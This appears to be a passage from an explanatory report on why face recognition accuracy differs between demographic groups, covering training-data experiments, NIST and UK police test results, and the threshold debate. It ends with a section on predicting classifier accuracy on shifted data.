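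Wang and colleagues had already compared training on an unbalanced collection, CASIA-WebFace, with training on a balanced one. They used the same network and the same training method, ArcFace, each time:

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (85% of photographs Caucasian) | 84.9% | 84.0% | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| Balanced, 3,500 people per group | 91.0% | 90.6% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
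| 7,000 people from the tested group only | 90.9% | 91.3% | 93.7% | 90.4% |

Balanced training reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 8.2 points to 3.3. Balance cannot explain the whole improvement, because accuracy also rose on Caucasian faces even though the balanced collection had far fewer Caucasian photographs. Its photographs may have been better. Each model in the last row trained only on the tested group, with twice as many people from that group as the balanced collection had, but only the Asian score improved. Much of what a network learns from one group's faces therefore seems to work on other groups, though the balanced collection also had twice as many people in total.

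Wang and Deng kept the training set at 12,000 people and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, splitting the rest equally among the other groups. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on Caucasian faces and fell from 84.2% to 83.0% on African faces, so the gap grew from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points. The training mix had an effect, but a modest one for such a large change.

### Training on one group at a time

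Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested what each group's photographs contribute on their own. They used four kinds of model, all built on the ResNet-50 network and differing mainly in their loss function. VGGFace2 learns to name the people in the training photographs. CenterLoss also pulls each person's embeddings towards a common centre, while SphereFace and ArcFace require a wider angle between the embeddings of different people. The team trained each kind five times on each BUPT-Balancedface group of 7,000 people, which made 80 models, and tested every model on all four RFW groups.

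Here are the average accuracies for ArcFace, the most accurate of the four. The last column is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean. Gwilliam and colleagues use variance to measure racial bias. The values here are calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Trained on | Tested on African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
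| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 14.6 |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% | 23.8 |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 42.2 |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 31.7 |

Each of these models recognised faces from the group it trained on better than faces from other groups, as the other-race effect would predict. But on Asian faces, the models trained on African or Caucasian faces beat the one trained on Asian faces, and the same happened with Indian faces. This was true of all four kinds of model. If under-representation were the only cause of the gaps, training only on Asian faces should have given the best results on Asian faces.

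The Asian and Indian photographs may have been poor training data mainly because of their framing, rather than the faces in them. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces fill more of the picture in these photographs than in the test photographs. They mention only resizing the images, whereas Wang and colleagues used facial landmarks to align and crop every face. When Wang and colleagues trained ArcFace on 7,000 people from one group, their results were higher than Gwilliam and colleagues' by about 5 points for African and Caucasian faces, 15 for Indian faces and 19 for Asian faces. Aligning and cropping the faces is a likely explanation for the difference, but the two teams' networks also differed in other ways.

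### Changing the racial mix

Gwilliam and colleagues then trained ArcFace on 89 racial mixes, always with 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each. These are six of the results:

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
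| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 40.9 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 0.6 |

Training on African faces alone gave slightly higher average accuracy than balanced training. Accuracy also varied less between groups, because it rose by 7 points on African faces and fell by 3 on Caucasian faces. The researchers suggest that African faces are useful training data because their embeddings are well spread out while the four groups stay distinct.

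The mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces had the lowest variance in accuracy between groups, but only because the better-performing groups lost their advantage. Every group scored lower than with balanced training, and Caucasians lost almost 9 points. Even a model that guessed at random would have a variance of about zero. Worst-group accuracy ranks the training sets differently. It was 72.9% for the half-African, half-Caucasian mix, 71.7% for balanced training and 70.2% for the African-Asian mix, although the half-African, half-Caucasian mix had a higher variance than balanced training.

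Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since the paper gives only one result for each mix. Of the 22 unequal mixes closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix's 13.5, including one with extra Caucasian faces. Their average variance was 11.4. Adding Caucasian faces should not make the results more even, so 13.5 may be unusually high. The variance for African-only training is still lower than 11.4, but it was 14.6 in the earlier experiment, which used more people and photographs.

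The mixes also used only 90,000 photographs. When Wang and Deng trained ArcFace on all 1.3 million in BUPT-Balancedface, accuracy ranged from 93.7% on Asian faces to 96.2% on Caucasian ones. The variance was about 0.9, nearly as low as for the mix of African and Asian faces, and average accuracy was almost 24 points higher. The best mix for a small training set may not be the best for a large one. Even with the larger training set, the model made about 1.65 times as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones.

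In a last experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues enlarged one group's share of a balanced set by adding photographs either of people already in the set or of new people. Photographs of people already in the set nearly always helped more than the same number of photographs of new people. Adding photographs of Caucasian people already in the set improved accuracy on African faces almost exactly as much as on Caucasian ones.

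### Women, men and the share of training data

Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame have tested several explanations one at a time and review the results in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). Much of this work concerns women, who often have a higher false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) than men.

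Vítor Albiero, Kevin Bowyer and a colleague tested whether the shortage of women in training data was responsible. They trained the same network separately on five datasets, each with 22,499 people and about 1.9 million photographs, and varied only the share of women. They then tested the five resulting networks on MORPH, a collection of US mugshots. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each network accepted at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%.

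| Women in training data | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African-American men | African-American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 99.81% | 97.88% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 99.78% | 98.58% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 99.72% | 98.44% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 99.43% | 98.85% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | 94.79% | 98.35% |

Training data matter, because training only on women reversed the accuracy gap between men and women. But training on equal shares of men and women did not close it. That network still missed 2.55% of Caucasian women's pairs, compared with 0.76% of Caucasian men's. Even the network trained only on women did worse on Caucasian women than the network trained only on men did on Caucasian men. Under-representation therefore cannot fully explain the gap. The gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data, but for Caucasians this was mostly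 because accuracy on men fell.

### Hairstyles, face shape and similarity

Albiero and colleagues next used software to mark which pixels in the test photographs showed the face rather than hair, neck or background. In most of the mugshots, the face took up 25% to 45% of a woman's picture and 45% to 70% of a man's, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and sides of the face. The researchers then masked the outer part of every picture and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face.

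With these photographs, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was equal to men's or slightly lower, for both Caucasians and African Americans. In a collection of Asian celebrities' photographs, the gap between women and men narrowed but did not close. The network had been trained mostly on men and was not retrained, so most of women's extra false non-matches in the mugshots came from how much of the face was visible. This is strong evidence that the training data alone does not explain that kind of error.

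Women still had a higher false match rate (FMR) than men. To examine this, the researchers took one photograph of each person and repeatedly merged the most similar embeddings into clusters. Women's faces merged sooner than men's, and the difference was largest where the gap in FMR was largest. This shows that the network's embeddings of women's faces were more similar, but the network was trained on fewer women than men, so the experiment does not establish the review's conclusion that women's faces are inherently more similar. However, when the researchers trained networks on equal numbers of women and men, pairs of different women still got higher similarity scores than pairs of different men, so balancing the numbers alone does not remove the effect.

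Face size and shape seem to matter less. Using three-dimensional scans, the same research group compared people with wide and narrow faces, then selected men whose faces varied in height about as much as women's, and finally matched men and women on the ratio of face width to height. The similarity scores did not change noticeably in any of these tests. This is evidence against these measurements as causes, though other differences in facial structure could still matter.

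### Photograph quality and skin tone

One racial group can have more false matches but fewer misses than another, which further complicates comparisons between races. Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, ran four systems on the MORPH dataset. All four generally gave African-American pairs higher similarity scores than Caucasian pairs, whether the two photographs showed one person or two. With one threshold for everyone, African Americans therefore had a higher false match rate and a lower false non-match rate.

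The researchers also compared the groups with separate thresholds, each giving an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Two systems then missed fewer Caucasian pairs, and the other two missed fewer African-American ones. One of the latter was a network whose training data had, by the researchers' estimate, five or six Caucasians for every African American. They measured how well it separated same-person scores from different-person scores with

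d′ = (mean same-person score − mean different-person score) / typical standard deviation

The d′ was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians, so a small share of the training data does not necessarily make a network worse, on average, at telling a group's members apart. But d′ describes typical scores, while false matches come from the rare pairs with extreme scores.

Poor photograph quality explains some of the failures to match two photographs of the same person, but not why African Americans had more false matches. A program that checks photographs against the international passport rules passed 57% of the Caucasian mugshots and 48% of the African-American ones, and the two groups' photographs differed markedly in brightness. When Krishnapriya and colleagues kept only the photographs that passed, accuracy improved for both groups, mainly because fewer same-person pairs had very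 low similarity scores. The accuracy gap shrank slightly in the systems that had favoured Caucasians.

Poor image quality can also reduce accuracy more for one group than for another. Wang and Deng added the same amounts of blur and noise to the photographs of African and Caucasian people in RFW and tested networks trained on balanced data. Accuracy fell for both groups, and the gap between them widened as the blur and noise increased.

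News reports often name darker skin as the cause of false matches. In later work described in the review, Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this on African-American men alone, to rule out the effect of other differences between races. They compared pairs of different men who scored just high enough to cause a false match with pairs that had ordinary scores. People who rated the men's skin tones found almost the same mix in both groups, whereas dark skin should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs if it caused false matches. The result was the same after the team corrected the photographs' colours and added automatic measurements. The team could not compare dark skin with pale skin, because almost none of the men had a light rating, and they did not examine false non-matches.

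### How the test pairs and labels affect the gap

The choice of test pairs can change the measured gap between groups even if the model stays the same. Cavazos and colleagues compared four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces and found that the gap grew as the pairs got harder, and that it also depended on the threshold and on which people were paired. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) found that when software classified one of two women as a man, the pair's similarity score was lower on average and a false match was less likely. The same was true when it classified one of two men as a woman. A test that pairs people at random will include many such dissimilar pairs and produce a low FMR. RFW selects difficult pairs instead, so its accuracies are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

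Wrong identity labels can distort very low error rates, although none of these experiments isolates their effect. Suppose a system's true FMR is 0.01%. If one in every 20,000 pairs labelled as different people actually shows the same person, and the system correctly accepts those pairs, the measured FMR will be about 0.015%. If such mistakes are more common in one group, the test will show a gap between groups that does not exist. Krishnapriya, Albiero and their colleagues reduced this risk by removing or correcting mislabelled photographs.

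Errors in group labels usually have the opposite effect, because randomly mixing two groups makes their results more alike. But the errors in RFW's labels are not random. It leaves out Africans and Caucasians whose race Face++ could not estimate consistently, but does not filter Asians and Indians this way. Gwilliam and colleagues also note that their training set puts everyone into one of four categories, sometimes regardless of how people identify themselves.

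*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 547,519 video frames of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, labelled with the race or colour they had declared to the electoral authorities. The categories are those of the Brazilian census, including *parda*, which has no direct equivalent in the US and European schemes. For each frame, an ArcFace model had to find the right person among 70,861 official portraits.

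The team sorted the frames into easy, medium and hard by how similar each was to the person's portrait. The model identified 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. Accuracy differed noticeably between groups only on the hard frames, where it was highest for white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians, and then by yellow and indigenous ones. When the right person might not be in the gallery, indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy and yellow politicians the lowest.

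These results fit the earlier finding that gaps widen as photographs get worse, but the sorting makes them hard to interpret. Easy frames are defined as those a network scores as similar to the right portrait, so high accuracy on them is nearly guaranteed for every group. A group that the network performs poorly on may simply have more frames in the hard set. Diano and colleagues tested only one model and did not vary its training data, so the study cannot show whether training caused the differences. They also warn that quotas and public campaign funding may influence what politicians declare, so even official self-declared labels may not be fully consistent.

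## How large are the differences between groups in face recognition systems in use?

In commercial face recognition, false match rates often differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more, and for some algorithms by a factor of several hundred. False non-match rates usually differ much less. These differences depend heavily on the algorithm, the threshold and the people in the gallery, so measuring them on one system gives little information about another.

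### One threshold for groups with different scores

False match rates differ between groups because a system applies one threshold to everyone, while its similarity scores are higher for some groups than for others. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow bell curves with the same spread in groups A and B, but group B's mean is half a standard deviation higher. The table shows the share of each group's pairs that reach the threshold.

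| Threshold (standard deviations above A's mean) | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.023% | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.00034% | 12 |

A shift in scores that barely changes the average multiplies the error rate, because false matches come from the far end of the score distribution. A stricter threshold increases the ratio between the groups' error rates but reduces the absolute difference. Someone can therefore make a system look fair or unfair by choosing which of the two to quote.

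If group B's same-person scores are also half a standard deviation higher, group B has fewer misses. For example, if group A's same-person scores average 7 on the same scale and the threshold is 5, the system misses 2.3% of same-person pairs in group A and 0.6% in group B. Krishnapriya and colleagues found this pattern for African Americans in mugshots.

In this example, raising group B's threshold by half a standard deviation would give both groups the same error rates. Operators seldom do this because, as NIST explains, a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. It would first have to classify the person by group, and it would make some mistakes.

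False non-matches also depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that collects the agency's results on differences between groups. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, too much light can overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. An operator can correct these faults, but groups still differ in their false match rates even when every photograph is good.

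### NIST's measurements since 2019

NIST published its first large study of these gaps, *Demographic Effects*, in December 2019. The agency ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. In comparisons of visa and immigration photographs, false matches were generally most common among people from Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China, however, had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

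Those algorithms are now old, but NIST still tests new ones as developers submit them. Its one-to-one table, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people from the same group, with each algorithm's threshold set to give an overall FMR of 0.003%. Pairing people within groups resembles the case of an impostor who chooses the passport of someone who looks similar.

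The table summarises the gaps in several ways that can give very different impressions. Suppose four groups have 1, 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons:

- The worst rate is 100 times the best.
- It is 18 times the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together, or 5.6.
- It is 3.6 times the ordinary average, which is 28.

The first measure is the least stable. If one of the best groups had half a false match per million instead of one, the ratio would double to 200, though no one's risk would change noticeably. With 50 groups, the highest and lowest rates also depend partly on chance.

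False positive rates can differ greatly between groups even when an algorithm is accurate overall. In March 2025, the most accurate system was 358 times as likely to produce a false positive for a woman over 65 from West Africa as for a man between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. This figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, as cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

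The gap between groups varied widely among algorithms in NIST's separate tests of one-to-many search, which it described in December 2025. In these tests, algorithms search a gallery of about 350,000 people for people who are not in it. NIST points to one result in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. Buyers can therefore avoid much of the gap through their choice of product.

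The figures of 200 and 19 differ partly because the gallery contains more people from some groups than from others. A woman from East Asia can be falsely matched with far more people of her own group than a woman from West Africa can.

| Women born in | Number in gallery | Relative to Eastern Europe | FPIR relative to Eastern Europe | Approximate ratio per enrolled woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 3.4 | 200 | 60 |
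| West Africa | 10,675 | 0.38 | 19 | 50 |

The last column divides the ratio of error rates by the ratio of numbers. This calculation relies on three assumptions: nearly all false matches are with women of the same group, error rates are low enough to grow in proportion to the gallery, and the groups have similar numbers of photographs per person. If these hold, the algorithms are about equally bad at telling women apart within each group. NIST warns that its FPIR figures do not generalise to other galleries for this reason.

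NIST also uses country of birth in place of ethnicity, which its records do not contain, and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. This makes the groups more distinct, but the results do not directly give error rates for groups such as Black Americans or British Asians.

### The same algorithm in two different galleries

Patrick Grother, who presents much of NIST's work on face recognition, gave a talk to computer scientists in June 2026 that showed how much one algorithm's FMR can vary by country (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). The results are for a one-to-one algorithm from Innovatrics, tested on men aged 20 to 35 with the same threshold for every country. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for FPIR to convert each FMR into the chance that a search of 1,000 enrolled men from the same country returns a false match.

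| Both men born in | FMR | Calculated FPIR, 1,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4% |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 24% |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 47% |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 48% |

The threshold had a nominal FMR of 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. An operator who relied on that figure would expect false matches in 3% of searches, which is nearly right for the Polish men but far too low for the Ghanaian men. To lower the FPIR for the Ghanaian men to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that gave them an FMR of about 1 in 100,000, roughly 1/64 of the measured rate.

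The chance of a false match depends as much on the people in the gallery as on the person in the photograph. The FMR between a man from Ghana and one from Poland was about one in a million, the lowest value on the chart. If the 1,000 enrolled men were all Polish, a search for a Ghanaian man who was not enrolled would return a false match only about 0.1% of the time. The FMR also varies widely within Africa, which a single "African" category would hide. Between a man from Ghana and one from Kenya, it was under 1 in 8,000.

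These calculations treat a search as 1,000 separate comparisons, each with the same chance of a false match. NIST cautions that some search algorithms work differently, so only a direct test can establish their error rates. An operator would also normally choose a stricter threshold for a search than for a passport check. The 4% and 48% therefore illustrate how a gap in one-to-one comparisons grows in a search, but they are not measurements of a system in use.

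### The UK Police National Database

The UK police are a more direct case, because a laboratory tested the version of the software they use. Officers can use software from the company Cognitec to compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database gained face search in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a Home Office account of the test.

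The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test, whose subjects were 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. All had agreed to be photographed. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The laboratory photographed them in custody style, with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and they also took selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody pictures, with about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

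The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the gallery. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of them. Recognition was therefore nearly perfect for every group, as long as the person was in the gallery and someone looked at the top result. But without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the gallery always returns another person's photograph.

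To see what a threshold does, the laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for people who were absent. The thresholds are on Cognitec's own scale.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
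| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, Black subjects' FPIR was about 140 times that of White subjects. The ratio is very uncertain because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what a single false positive would produce. But the rates clearly differ, since the laboratory found the difference between White subjects and the other two groups highly significant. At 0.70, the ratio fell to 4.4, but the absolute difference rose from about 5 percentage points to 39, as in the bell-curve example.

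The FPIR varied with sex and age as well as race. At 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so women account for almost all of the Black subjects' rate. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0%, although that difference could be due to chance. The rate was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over, and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger age bands.

### What a stricter threshold costs

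Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but it also made the system miss more people who were in the gallery. Misses increased much more for some groups than for others.

| Subjects | Missed at 0.80 | Missed at 0.85 | Missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| White | 1.3% | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| Black | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Black women | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
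| Black men | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |

Asian subjects had more false positives than White subjects at a threshold of 0.80 and fewer misses at 0.90, which is consistent with a simple shift in scores. Such a shift could also explain the difference between Black women and Black men. It does not explain the results for Black subjects as a whole, who had more false positives than White subjects at 0.80 and also more misses at 0.90. The software distinguished Black subjects less well, so no separate threshold for them could have removed both disadvantages.

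The two errors also affect different people. A false match may make a suspect of someone in the database, but it does not harm the unknown person in the crime-scene picture. A miss spares the person in the picture from further investigation, which hinders the police and, if that person is guilty, harms the public.

In this test, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, because the system found 97.4% of enrolled people with an FPIR of 0.2%. The laboratory judged that the differences between groups' FPIRs at that threshold were not statistically significant. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many pictures from crime scenes. Grother warns in his talk that very low resolution and turned heads can raise the false match rate as well as the miss rate, so a threshold chosen on good pictures may not work on bad ones.

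The real database is also more than 100 times the size of the test gallery, with over 19 million custody photographs according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Its demographic mix must also differ. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women make up 1% of the six groups and White men 69%, whereas each group made up a sixth of the test gallery. If custody photographs have the same mix as arrests, the real database holds about six times as many Black women as the test gallery and over 400 times as many White men. False positives would then rise for everyone but especially for White men, and the gap could be much smaller than in the test.

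### Who appears in the results

The mix of people the police search for also affects who is wrongly suggested. The laboratory recalculated its results for a set of searches that matched the arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, 13% of searches for absent people would return someone. This table compares the people searched for with the people who would come first in those false results.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top results |
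|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false results is nine times their share of the searches. With equal numbers of searches from all six groups, their share of the false results would be 37%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. This is reasonable for Black women, but the calculation still uses the balanced gallery. With more White men enrolled, as is likely in the real database, more of the false results would be White men.

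In South Wales, ethnic minority people were 24% of those whose faces police officers chose to check in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Because officers check minorities disproportionately often, even an algorithm with equal error rates across groups would produce more false matches per head among them.

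### The dispute over the threshold

The police knew about the gaps long before the public did. According to Liberty Investigates, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold in 2024 in response to the laboratory's early findings, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

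That fall is much steeper than expected from the laboratory's results, in which moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered TPIR by only seven points. Two explanations are possible. If the higher setting still found about 92% of enrolled people and produced almost no false positives, then only about 15% of searches were for people in the database, and most of the lost leads were false. If real crime-scene pictures score much lower than the test photographs, many of the lost leads were correct. The share of searches that return a face is not enough to tell which explanation is right; the police would also have to record how many of the suggested people were the right ones.

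According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary answers, Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, received the final report in April 2025 and had an updated version for publication in October 2025. The report came out on 5 December. On the same day, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told.

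The Home Office responded that trained officers check every result. It also said that it had bought a replacement algorithm, in which an independent test had found no statistically significant bias, and that operational testing would follow in early 2026. This result is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a bias and used the threshold the police will use. The old algorithm also showed no statistically significant gap in FPIR at a threshold of 0.85, even though the measured rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women.

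Liberty Investigates reports that by November 2025 police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but that no one knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. A later Liberty Investigates article, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. His photograph was on file only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021. One case does not show how common such arrests are or whether a higher threshold would have prevented this one, but the officers evidently had information that should have made them doubt the match.

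The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined those human checks in a report published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Some acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Manual checks reduce the harm from false matches, but the findings mean that the police cannot assume the checks remove it.

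According to CaraComp, the report found that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is far closer to the 56% under the old setting than to the 14% under the stricter one. The counts may cover different systems, so this only weakly suggests that forces were still using permissive settings. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the report, announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

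### Live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and its error rate can be calculated per alert or per face scanned. POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts but 0.0003% of faces scanned. Neither rate measures whether the errors fell equally on different groups, and ten errors are too few to tell.

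Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force suspended its live cameras after a study found the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups. When a group's scores are higher, a fixed threshold also finds more of its members who are on the watchlist, so the difference does not necessarily mean more false alerts. It may still be unfair, because a wanted Black person is then more likely to be stopped than a wanted White person who walks past the same camera.

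Shops use the same technology with fewer safeguards. NIST's slides mention the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023 the commission banned the company from using such systems for five years.

### Why these tests do not establish the cause

Vendors do not publish the photographs they use to train their commercial algorithms. Grother describes NIST's benchmarks as "black box" tests that protect developers' intellectual property. The agency runs the software and records the scores without learning how the developer made it. The National Physical Laboratory likewise tested a finished product. Such tests can precisely measure a gap between groups, but not how much of it the training data caused.

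NIST says that a group's scores can shift because the training data contained too few of its members, and that false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar. These explanations are compatible, since a network trained on few faces from a group may not have learned the features that distinguish those faces from one another. The 2019 result for Chinese algorithms supports the first explanation if their developers trained on more East Asian faces, but country of origin is only an indirect guide to training data, as it was for Phillips and colleagues. The controlled experiments that varied the training mix are better evidence that training data matter, although some gaps remained in those experiments even when the data were balanced.

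In NIST's search tests, some algorithms have gaps of 200 and others of 3 on the same photographs, so anatomical similarity alone cannot determine the size of the gap. Something that developers control must make a large difference, whether the data, the loss function or the way the software adjusts its scores. Many developers had not yet achieved small gaps when Grother (2024) listed false positives across demographic groups among the unsolved problems of face recognition.

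## Can performance on new data be predicted from performance on the old?

Performance on new data can often be predicted from performance on the old, at least for image classifiers trained on the same data. Once someone has tested enough models on both the old and new data, another model's accuracy on the old data usually predicts its accuracy on the new data closely. But the prediction fails on some real datasets, and on a few, models that do better on the old data do worse on the new. Other methods estimate accuracy on new data without any labels for that data. They do well on many shifts in the data, but no such method can work on all of them.

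### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded at about the same time, and gave crowdworkers nearly the same task. They then tested models from a decade of research.

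Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. These are five of the ImageNet models:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
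| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The size of the fall depended on how the researchers chose the photographs. Several workers judged whether each photograph showed a given object, and Recht and colleagues used the votes to build three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all with correctly labelled images. In the version described above, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. In the version with 85% it fell by 3.2 points, and in the version with 93% it rose by 2.1. In all three versions, new accuracy was close to a straight-line function of old accuracy, so the models' ranking was much more stable than their scores.

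### A straight line on the probit scale

The SQuAD models that Miller and colleagues ran on new kinds of text also lay close to straight lines. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across several image tasks, with more than 3,000 trained models. The fit is best when both accuracies are on the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

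Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where one more percentage point can halve the number of errors. The slope a and intercept b differ for each shift.

Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. For a model with 90% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, and Φ(0.78) gives a predicted target accuracy of about 78%. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the same steps give 1.64, then 1.14, then 87%. Raising source accuracy by five points therefore raises predicted target accuracy by about nine, and the loss from the shift shrinks from 12 points to 8.

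The table shows how well a line fits for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
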